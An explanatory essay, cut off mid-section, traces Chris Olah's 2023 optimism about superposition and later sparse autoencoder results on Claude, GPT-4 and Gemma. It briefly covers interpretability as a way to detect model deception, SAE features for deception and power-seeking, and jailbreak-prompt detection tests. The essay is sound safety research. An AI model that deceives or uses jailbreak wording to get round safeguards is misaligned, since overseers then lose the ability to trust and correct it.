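# Chris Olah's October 2023 thread on superposition, and what later work on sparse autoencoders showed

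## What Olah wrote, and the problem he had feared

On 5 October 2023 Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic, posted a thread on X about the prospects of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field try to work out what algorithms a neural network has learned by examining its internal parts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts Olah among the first to attempt this systematically.

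Olah's main reason to fear that the field would reach a dead end had been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In the thread, he wrote that he was now "very optimistic". He called what remained "primarily an engineering problem", which was hard but carried less fundamental risk.

Olah wrote the thread when his team published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the internal activity of a very small language model into thousands of mostly recognisable parts. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds a model's activity from only a few of these parts at a time. Olah was a co-author, and the team more or less shared his optimism. The paper's discussion section describes much of the remaining agenda as "a difficult engineering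 and scaling problem", and Anthropic's announcement, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, calls the next main obstacle one of "engineering rather than science".

Olah cautioned that the features "might not be 100% monosemantic", meaning that some might still respond to more than one thing. The model also had only one layer, while the language models people use have many. In a reply, he said he suspected that attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another, had a superposition problem of their own. Some evidence for this came from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), in which Adam Jermyn, Olah and Tom Henighan described toy models that had to learn more mutually incompatible patterns than they had attention heads. The models spread each pattern over at least two heads, so anyone who studied one head alone would have misread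 it. The sparse autoencoder in the October paper worked on a different part of the network and did not address this problem.

### Why reverse engineering needs separate parts

A neuron is a unit of a network that outputs a single number, which changes with the input. The numbers that a network's neurons output on a given input are called its activations. Researchers treat them as a vector, so a layer of 512 neurons gives a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Anyone with a copy of the network can record all of its activations and the weights that connect its neurons, but it is hard to know what these numbers mean.

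In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Olah compared reverse engineering a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program without its source code. A programmer can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, so anyone studying a compiled program has to divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each one holds. In Olah's analogy, a network's weights are the program's instructions and its activations are the memory.

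Dividing a network into parts matters because the number of possible combinations grows so fast. A network that tracks 100 properties, each either present or absent, can combine them in about 10³⁰ ways. No one could inspect every combination, and more effort wouldn't help much. But if the properties can be understood one at a time, 100 descriptions are enough.

The parts researchers hope to find are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", which suggests a direction for gender. When several features are present, the activation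 vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

This definition is loose. Olah has said that he has no compelling general definition, and he doesn't want to restrict features to concepts that humans already have, since a network might use others. This is a problem because whether a network contains a definite list of features at all depends partly on what counts as a feature.

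In the convenient case, each feature has its own neuron, and listing the neurons lists the features. Some neurons in image models come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, lists earlier examples of polysemanticity, including a 2020 finding by Geva and colleagues that neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. In Olah's analogy, a polysemantic neuron is a memory location that holds several unrelated variables, and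 a weight leading into it has no single meaning.

### How overlapping directions can store extra features

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis that would explain it. Each can occur without the other. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. Superposition can also occur where there are no natural neurons, as in the residual stream, the running vector in a transformer that every layer reads from and adds to.

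The hypothesis rests on how many directions fit in a space of n dimensions. Only n can be at right angles to each other, but if they may be slightly off a right angle, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, provided it can tolerate interference, the error that arises when overlapping features are active together.

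Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that trained networks do this in at least one simple setting. Their network receives a list x of feature strengths, squeezes it into fewer dimensions, and tries to rebuild the list:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions of the active features, and multiplying by Wᵀ then measures how far the sum points along each direction. The term b is an adjustable offset. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

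Three features can be represented in two dimensions by directions of length 1 set 120 degrees apart, with b = 0. The cosine of 120 degrees is −½, so each active feature adds −½ times its strength to the readings for the other two. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings are (1, −½, −½). ReLU sets the negative readings to 0 and returns (1, 0, 0), which matches the original strengths exactly even though there are fewer dimensions than features.

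When the first two features are active together, the readings are (½, ½, −1), and ReLU turns them into (½, ½, 0). The correct output is (1, 1, 0), so the network outputs both features at half their strength. When all three are active, the directions cancel and the output is zero.

Whether this arrangement is better depends on how often features are active together. Suppose that each one is active with probability p, independently of the others and always at strength 1. The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third, which gives a squared error of 1 whenever the third is active, or p on average. The 120-degree arrangement gives an error of 0 when one feature is active, ½ when two are, and 3 when all three are, for an average of 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

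| Probability that a feature is active | Average error, third feature dropped | Average error, three features overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

Overlap gives slightly more error than dropping a feature when features are common, but much less when they are rare. The error from dropping a feature shrinks in proportion to p, the probability that the feature is active, while the error from overlap shrinks roughly with p², because two rare features are seldom active at once.

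Storing all three features is worthwhile only because of the ReLU. Without it, the two −½ readings would produce a squared error of ½ whenever a single feature was active. Dropping one of the three features would instead give an average squared error of only ⅓. Elhage and colleagues point out that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

They also found that training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. Given five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important when all five were usually active. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so they interfere positively, and ReLU alone can't remove that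 interference; the network learned a slightly negative b to offset it. In a further experiment, networks with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more sparse inputs than they could have handled with separate neurons for each. Superposition therefore isn't limited to storage, and a network may be noisily running the computation of a much larger one.

These results came from networks whose features the researchers had invented, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Still, there was reason to expect more superposition in language models than in image models, because language has features that are much rarer than edges, which appear all over photographs. Olah used himself as an example: language models contain information about him, and he guessed that he comes up perhaps once in a hundred million tokens (the word fragments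 that such models process). A feature that rare is hardly ever active at the same time as another, so there is little reason to give it a dimension of its own.

The same reasoning suggests a solution. Cunningham and colleagues argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that if superposition is worthwhile only when features are rarely active, one can look for a set of directions such that a few of them add up to each activation vector. This is dictionary learning, a problem mathematicians had studied for decades, and a sparse autoencoder is a way of attempting it with little compute.

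### What failure would have cost

In a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah named two big obstacles to making interpretability useful for safety. One was scale, because researchers had understood only a few tiny circuits and the models were enormous. He was fairly optimistic about that. The other was superposition, which he called his "real fear", and he expected much of the field's usefulness to "rise or fall" on it. He worried that a feature that is almost never active, lying along a direction nobody had thought to examine, could one day switch on and change what the model does.

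Three months later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described what he hoped to build once the problem was solved. Large models have far too many features for anyone to study one by one, so he hoped to find organisation among them, as there is in image models. Features there often come in families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, and the weights between families follow the same pattern. Someone who understands the pattern doesn't need to study every member. But interference is lowest when a network overlaps unrelated features, and this disrupts the organisation Olah was relying on.

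Handing the work to AI systems wouldn't have avoided the problem either. OpenAI researchers had recently used one language model to write explanations of another's neurons. Olah thought such methods might be very important, but as far as he knew they all still needed a solution to superposition. An automated explainer has to make sense of the same mix of unrelated concepts in a polysemantic neuron as a human does.

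The most ambitious goal was to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Testing can't establish that, since no set of tests covers every situation. Olah very tentatively suggested that if researchers had a complete list of features, they might be able to check whether each one takes part in deliberate deception. Elhage and colleagues had accordingly defined a "solution to superposition" as any method that lets researchers enumerate all of a model's features. An incomplete list could miss the rare feature that Olah was worried about.

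Olah distrusted linear probes as a foundation. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen concept, and it is the standard tool for researchers who want to skip the list and search directly for the concepts they care about. An image model may have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes one layer before it has any detector for a dog's head. A probe trained on that earlier layer will still seem to find a dog-head detector, because the snout, fur and eye detectors predict a dog's head so well. Searching only for chosen concepts can also miss those the researcher never thought of.

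Olah expected some valuable work to survive even if superposition proved intractable, but he feared that researchers would lose the plan to start from parts they had verified and build up to claims about a whole model. In May 2023 that outcome was still quite possible. Anthropic's team reported that dictionary learning had turned up some suggestive patterns, but nothing that persuaded them these were the "fundamental truth" of the models and not just a convenient way of looking at them.

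### Three claims in one thread

Olah's October posts run together three claims that could fare differently.

The narrowest claim is that sparse autoencoders decompose a small model well. Other people can check this by repeating the experiment and examining the features. The claim could be entirely correct even if the autoencoders missed some of that model's features.

The claim that the remaining work is mainly engineering is a forecast. It implies that researchers will be able to interpret larger models by using more computing power, more data and better training methods, without a new idea about what to look for. The forecast would be wrong if bigger autoencoders kept running into problems that extra computing power didn't fix, no matter how good the results on the small model were.

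The claim that fundamental risk has fallen is harder to test, because it concerns the chance that the whole approach cannot work. The claim could be true and later results could still be disappointing, because a risk can fall and still be large. Bricken and colleagues themselves wrote that even a full solution to superposition would leave "at least one other fundamental barrier", which was getting from an enormous number of small findings to an understanding of the whole model. The claim also depends on superposition being the right description of the difficulty. If networks don't represent the world as a long list of separate directions, a better method for finding such directions reduces the risk by less than Olah thought.

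## The evidence Olah had in October 2023

Most of the evidence that a sparse autoencoder can decompose a small model comes from one tiny language model, which Bricken and colleagues trained for this purpose. They described it as roughly the simplest language model that they "profoundly don't understand".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation vector x and produces an approximate copy of it, x̂, in two steps:

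f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first step, the encoder, subtracts a fixed baseline vector b_d from the activation vector and multiplies the result by the matrix W_e, which has one row for each feature. Each row measures how far the activation vector points along one direction. The encoder then adds an offset b_e, and ReLU turns any negative value into zero, so b_e sets how high the measurement must be for the feature to count as active. The result, f, is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero.

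The second step is the decoder. Each column of W_d is a direction of length 1 in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature, sums the results and adds the baseline back.

Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large set of activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

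The first term is the squared reconstruction error. It isn't enough by itself, because a dictionary with thousands of directions in 512 dimensions can produce the same vector in infinitely many ways. The second term distinguishes between them by penalizing total feature strength. Suppose x has length 1 and points halfway between two perpendicular directions in the dictionary. Rebuilding it from those two takes a strength of 0.71 for each, or 1.41 in total. If the dictionary also has a direction along x, a strength of 1 is enough. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours dictionaries in which common activation vectors need only a few features.

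The number λ sets the size of the penalty on feature strengths. When a feature of true strength a is active alone, (a − f)² + λf is smallest at f = a − λ/2. The autoencoder's value for the feature is therefore too low by λ/2, or zero if the true strength is less than λ/2. Raising λ gives fewer active features but less accurate copies. The directions must keep a length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

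Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. People or language models label each feature afterwards, based on the text on which it is active. Calling these units "features" assumes that they match something the model represents, and most of the tests in the paper are meant to check that assumption.

The team tried several more powerful dictionary-learning methods but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover information the model itself can't use. An autoencoder is built much like the layer it analyses, so it should be about as good at separating features as the model is.

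### The model and its dictionaries

The language model has one layer with 512 neurons. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, then ran it on 40 million passages and recorded its neurons' activations. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of these activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072.

Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never became active on a test set of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active less than once in a million tokens and behaved oddly in other ways. The team excluded both groups, which left 3,636.

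### One feature under test

Arabic script is convenient for testing because a program can recognise it from the character codes. It accounts for 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but for 81 per cent of the tokens on which one feature is active. That share rises to 98 per cent when the feature's activation is above 5 and falls to 25 per cent when the feature is barely active. Strong activations matter most because they affect the model's output more, but the team accepted that there might be some polysemanticity in the weak ones.

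The feature also misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a second Arabic feature was active each time instead. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation strength and the program's output was 0.74.

An autoencoder could pick up patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. To check this, the team subtracted the feature's contribution from the activations and ran the rest of the model. The model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. They also held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers from 1 to 10, and the output changed in line with the Arabic label. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on their effects on the output, so this agreement is good evidence that the model uses the feature.

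Examining neurons one at a time would not have revealed the Arabic feature. The neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the feature's direction.

The team ran the same tests on features for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), with similar results. They said they chose these three and the first feature because all four were easy to check, so the tests don't establish how good a typical feature is.

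### The rest of the dictionary

The team relied most on human judgement to assess how interpretable the features were. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because polysemantic neurons often seem to respond to a single thing if one examines only their strongest activations. The maximum score was 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a guess about what the neuron represented. Jermyn was the only rater and had a stake in the result, and the sample was small, but it is hard to see how bias could produce a gap that wide in a blinded test.

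The automated tests covered far more features. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to predict how active the feature would be on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. When Claude had to pick out the tokens that a feature or neuron made more likely, it was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

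A control experiment showed that a feature can score well on the first of these automated tests, predicted activity, without reflecting anything the model learned. The team shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than features from the real one. Many of them were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them very easy to describe. The two models did differ on the other tests. Claude's guesses about output tokens were no better than chance for the shuffled model, and Jermyn's ratings favoured the real one.

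Bricken and colleagues were least sure how much of the layer they had explained. They replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's copy and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. It got worse by 21 per cent as much as when they set all the neurons to zero, so they counted 79 per cent of the layer's contribution as recovered. With the largest dictionary, the figure was 94.5 per cent. They warned readers to take these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". Zeroing a whole layer is especially harmful to the model, which inflates the percentages, and they could reach similar percentages by training a new model with far fewer neurons. The last few per cent may also require a disproportionate number of rare features.

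The team then trained a second model from a different random starting point and gave it its own autoencoder. They paired each feature in the first model with the feature in the second whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they did the same with neurons. The Arabic feature had a match at 0.91. These results make it unlikely that the features are accidents of a single training run. But both models had the same design and learned from the same text, so the team called this the most minimal kind of universality one could hope for. Older work on other models provided stronger, though more anecdotal, evidence, since researchers had already found a base64 neuron and several similar features there.

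### Features that split, and features that trigger each other

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and different sizes give different features. The 512-feature dictionary has one feature for base64, the 4,096-feature dictionary has three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more. The team called this feature splitting.

The finer features reflect real differences in the text. One of the three base64 features responds mainly to letters and another to digits. This difference is useful because two digits in a row usually form a single token, so a token made of digits is unlikely to come before another one. The third feature puzzled the team until they noticed that it responds to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. No one had thought to look for that distinction, and a linear probe for base64 wouldn't have found it.

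*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 explainer for general readers, describes a feature that is active on the word "God" and makes "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla" more likely to follow. According to the explainer, a finer dictionary would probably separate the deity from Godzilla.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has an ideal set of very specific features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary merges each cluster into one summary feature. If so, researchers needn't worry much about choosing the right dictionary size. They could use a small dictionary for an overview and a larger one for detail.

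The method may also cause some of the splitting. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics. A model could represent "the" and "physics" separately and combine them. But the training objective penalizes one combined feature less than two separate ones, for the same reason that it favored one direction over two in the example above. The team acknowledged that the penalty might favor combined features too strongly. They still suspected that many of these features were real, because a model that represents "the in physics" as a single feature can make sharper predictions about the next word than one that adds two general tendencies together.

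In the thread, Olah also singled out a finding that the paper calls "finite state automata", a computer science term for simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. One feature makes certain tokens more likely, and when the model produces one of those tokens, the token activates another feature. Two features together can produce variable names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. One is active on the capitalised words and predicts an underscore, and the other is active on the underscore and predicts another capitalised word. A system of four features produces simple HTML, the code behind web pages.

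These systems show that features can help explain behaviour that unfolds over several words. They are weaker evidence that researchers could trace a computation inside a large model, because the features influence each other only through the text. The features fit together because capitals and underscores alternate in the training data, not because the model learned the systems as mechanisms. The clearest examples come from the smallest dictionary, and they become more complicated as features split in larger dictionaries.

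### Support from other researchers

A group outside Anthropic also got these results. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors, appeared on 15 September 2023, about three weeks before the Anthropic paper. The group worked with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two public models with several layers, and mostly studied the residual stream instead of neurons. Each autoencoder took under an hour to train on a single graphics processor.

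In an automated test like Anthropic's, their features scored well above individual dimensions, random directions and the results of two older statistical methods. They also tested whether they could trace a specific behaviour to particular features. Given a sentence like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should answer "Bob". The researchers replaced Bob with Vanessa, recorded the features, and copied some of them into the model while it read the original sentence. They could change the answer by copying fewer features than they needed with principal component analysis, a standard way of dividing data into perpendicular directions.

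Their results were also less clean than Anthropic's. The advantage in the automated test shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one. Autoencoders may work less well there, or automated explanations may fail on features whose meaning lies in their effect on the output. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's copy raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so the copy had lost a good deal of information that the model uses. They had "mixed success" on neurons, which Anthropic had studied, because many features never became active.

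Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whom Anthropic's team had invited to comment, trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model. In a note published alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, he wrote that the core results "seem to replicate". But more than half of his features were almost never active, and these shared nearly the same encoder direction, which he couldn't interpret.

Together these results strongly support Olah's narrowest claim. In three efforts on different models, autoencoders produced many features that people can understand, and the two papers also showed that changing such features changes the output in sensible ways.

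### From a small model to an engineering problem

There was less evidence for the forecast. More training data had made the features seem sharper, and bigger dictionaries had recovered more of the layer's contribution. The method had also worked to some extent on models with several layers. The difficulties Anthropic's team stressed were about cost. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 features per neuron would need an autoencoder of about 20 billion parameters. Many features would be so rare that the autoencoder might have to be trained on much of the large model's training text, and it could end up costing more to train than the model itself. AI companies have a lot of experience with such problems. Even so, Anthropic called engineering only the "next primary obstacle" in its announcement, so scientific obstacles could still come later.

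The weakest point in the inference is that the team had no good way to measure whether a change had helped, as engineers usually can. Bricken and colleagues had spent considerable time looking for a metric and hadn't found one. They had hoped that the best dictionary would be the one that described the activations most compactly, but compactness didn't track how interpretable the features were. They described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent, and the check they trusted most was a person reading examples. Without such a metric, a team could spend a hundred times more on computing and still not know whether its features were any closer to the ones the model uses.

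A one-layer model also leaves out much of what makes large models hard to understand. Its features act almost directly on the choice of the next token, so researchers can check a feature by looking at the tokens it promotes. In a deep model, a feature in an early layer may matter only through its effects on many later ones. The team noted that the one-layer model's simplicity made its features more likely to be plain directions, but potentially made the results less likely to carry over to deeper models. They found the work on Pythia reassuring, but those models were still tiny, and the automated scores there had got worse with depth. The one-layer model also had few abstract concepts. Its features for people were narrow, and the team found nothing clearly like the emotion neurons that researchers had reported in a larger model of images and text. The team therefore couldn't use this model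 to test whether an autoencoder could find something like an intention to deceive.

Even here the list of features was incomplete. The largest dictionary had 256 features for every neuron, and the team was still finding new and rarer features as the dictionaries grew. Olah's original fear was about a rare feature that nobody had found, and these experiments did not show how many features were left to find.

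Feature splitting might not end at all. Before this work, the team had pictured features as separate directions spread out fairly evenly. After finding clusters of features, they decided this picture was incomplete and suggested that some features might be continuous, with the model representing a whole curve or surface of related values. A dictionary can only approximate a curve with a set of separate directions, and a bigger dictionary would use more of them without ever reaching a "correct" number. The team suggested that this might be why features kept splitting. If so, researchers would also have to decide what a feature is, and more computing power alone wouldn't settle that.

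## Larger models, new obstacles and tests of usefulness, 2024 to 2025

Within eight months, Anthropic's team had applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company offered to customers. The team trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*).

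Some features are far more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One is active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, including a misspelt variable name, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Another is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in languages such as Chinese, Greek and Vietnamese, and also on pictures of the bridge, although the team trained the autoencoders only on text.

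The team used this feature for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a chosen direction. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also found features for deception, secrecy and power-seeking, but cautioned that a model can have a feature for lying without being inclined to lie.

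Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary and 65 per cent of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

In June 2024, OpenAI researchers showed that better training could prevent most of this waste. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7 per cent were dead. Without their fixes, the share reached 90 per cent in some runs. One fix was to start each feature with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. Another was an extra training term that made dead features model the error left by the live ones.

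Gao and colleagues also replaced the penalty on feature strengths with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k strongest features for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero. This removes the penalty's bias toward underestimating feature strengths. Both teams found that error fell fairly predictably as they used more compute. These results fit Olah's description of an engineering problem well.

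It was harder to judge how good the results were. By the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, which compares using the autoencoder's copy of the activations with setting them all to zero, OpenAI's autoencoder recovered 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's performance. Gao and colleagues also distrusted this measure, and preferred to compare GPT-4 running on the autoencoder's copy with language models trained with less compute. GPT-4 then predicted text as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute.

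A curve also fitted their measurements better if it included some error that would remain however much compute they used. This error could come from random noise in the activations or from structure that a sparse autoencoder can't capture.

### Olah's five hurdles

In July 2024 Olah took stock in "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A year earlier, he wrote, he would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem. After so much progress on it, he now saw five other hurdles:

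- Missing features: even the largest dictionaries leave out much of what a model represents.
- Cross-layer superposition: a model may build up one feature over several layers, so researchers who study a single layer see only part of it.
- Attention superposition: a model may spread one attention pattern over several heads, as in the toy models of May 2023.
- Interference weights: when features overlap, the weights between them include accidental connections that serve no purpose.
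- Getting from small parts to the whole: a list of millions of features and their connections is not yet an understanding of the model.

Three of these are forms of superposition. Sparse autoencoders had made progress on what Olah called its "basic form", in which features overlap within one set of activations.

Olah was still optimistic, because the basic form of the problem had blocked work on many later ones, while researchers could work on the new obstacles in parallel. But he and his colleagues no longer described the remaining work as mainly engineering. In May, Templeton and colleagues, including Olah, had written that some of the limitations of their work were "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research".

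In March 2025, Anthropic published work on circuit tracing that partly addressed cross-layer superposition. It used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If a model builds up a concept over ten layers, the transcoder can represent it as one feature instead of ten.

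### Features too rare to find

Missing features are the obstacle closest to Olah's original fear. In another note in the July update, he suggested that most features might be "dark matter", too rare for researchers to observe directly. A dictionary with 13 million working features had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found.

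Templeton and colleagues had found a similar gap for London. Sonnet could name every borough, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. They also estimated that a dictionary has an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency in the training text is about one divided by the number of working features. In July, Olah wrote that Claude could identify him, but that the team was still far from finding a "Chris Olah" feature. If his name came up once in a hundred million tokens, an even chance of finding that feature would take a dictionary with about 100 million working features, about eight times as many as the largest one had.

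The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of data. If the autoencoder needs to see each feature a fixed number of times, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features, so a hundred times as many features would take 10,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed for autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations grew more slowly, roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. That would reduce the increase in compute to about 2,000 times, but they expected the trend to break down eventually. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature with current methods would take much more compute than training the model.

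Olah's estimate may be too high, because a concept doesn't always need its own feature. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A model could represent many coffee shops in a similar way.

Missing features are a serious problem for sparse autoencoders as a solution to superposition, because Elhage and colleagues had defined a solution as a way to enumerate all the features. The missing features are not evidence against superposition itself, which is most useful to a network when it has many rare features to store. Olah thought a far more efficient kind of dictionary learning was possible but very uncertain.

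### Why interference weights might be pivotal

Even with a complete list of features, researchers would need to know how features affect one another. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, used the toy network from 2022 to show why this is difficult. The network is trained to return the same feature strengths it receives, so ideally each feature would affect only its own output. But when three features share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, each has a weight of 1 to its own output and −½ to each of the other two. The −½ weights are interference weights, a side effect of fitting three features into two dimensions, but a researcher could mistake them for evidence that the network had learned to make each feature suppress the others.

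Interference weights are easy to spot here because the ideal weights are known. In a real model, they can be the same size as useful weights, so researchers can't just discard the small ones. They could remove each weight in turn and measure whether the model's predictions get worse, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features in each of two layers have 10¹⁴ possible connections, and Olah and colleagues worried that they would eventually need billions of features.

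Anthropic's circuit-tracing work largely avoids the problem of interference weights by explaining one response at a time. Its attribution graphs show how features contributed to a model's output on a particular prompt. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, so most interference weights have no effect there.

But an explanation of one response can't establish that "a model will never lie". That requires a global analysis of what the model would do on any prompt. To do one, researchers would have to separate the useful weights from the accidental ones, called interference weights. Olah and colleagues therefore suggested that whether one can ignore them "may be the pivotal question in whether global mechanistic analysis is possible".

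Ignoring interference weights may not be safe. They affect what the model does, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues thought these weights probably matter little for alignment, but they weren't fully convinced.

This problem would remain even if sparse autoencoders worked perfectly. It suggests that superposition is a bigger obstacle than it seemed when researchers were only looking for features.

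### A test on harmful requests

Other researchers began to ask whether sparse autoencoders could do any useful task better than simpler methods. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks, or wording meant to get around a model's refusals. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks and some harmless requests that looked harmful. They expected detectors built from a few SAE features to do well on these prompts because such detectors should pick up the concept itself, whereas a linear probe could also learn accidental patterns in the training data.

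Instead, the linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means that the detector ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Detectors that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Those with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

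The autoencoders also lost relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations, the probes scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. On familiar kinds of prompts, the drop was only about 0.002.

These results don't count against superposition. If anything, the linear probe's success supports one of its assumptions, that models represent concepts as directions. It is less clear how much the results count against sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders may have missed a feature for harmful intent, or the model may have no such feature and the probe was combining many others. Smith and colleagues thought several explanations were probably partly right.

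The comparison also favoured linear probes, because the team had thousands of labelled examples. In an earlier comparison by Templeton and colleagues, which used only the few examples they needed to pick out a feature, the probe directions were impossible to interpret and mostly failed to steer the model. The probes' success also does little to address Olah's fear of a dangerous feature nobody has thought to look for.

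Sparse autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues notice an unexpected problem in their data. A feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But autoencoders may not be necessary for finding such problems. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods were about as good at revealing them.

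Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Their own experiment alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups had reported disappointing results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes were better at detecting deception. The team argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big advance, it should be easier to find tasks where they outperform other methods. The team still considered them useful for exploration and thought some of their flaws might be fixable.

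### Steering against simple baselines

Steering had provided some of the most striking evidence for SAE features, but the Golden Gate Bridge example did not compare SAEs with other steering methods. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, made that comparison. A model has to follow an instruction, such as "write a poem", while steering pushes it towards a concept such as baseball. GPT-4o gives the response 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the final score zero.

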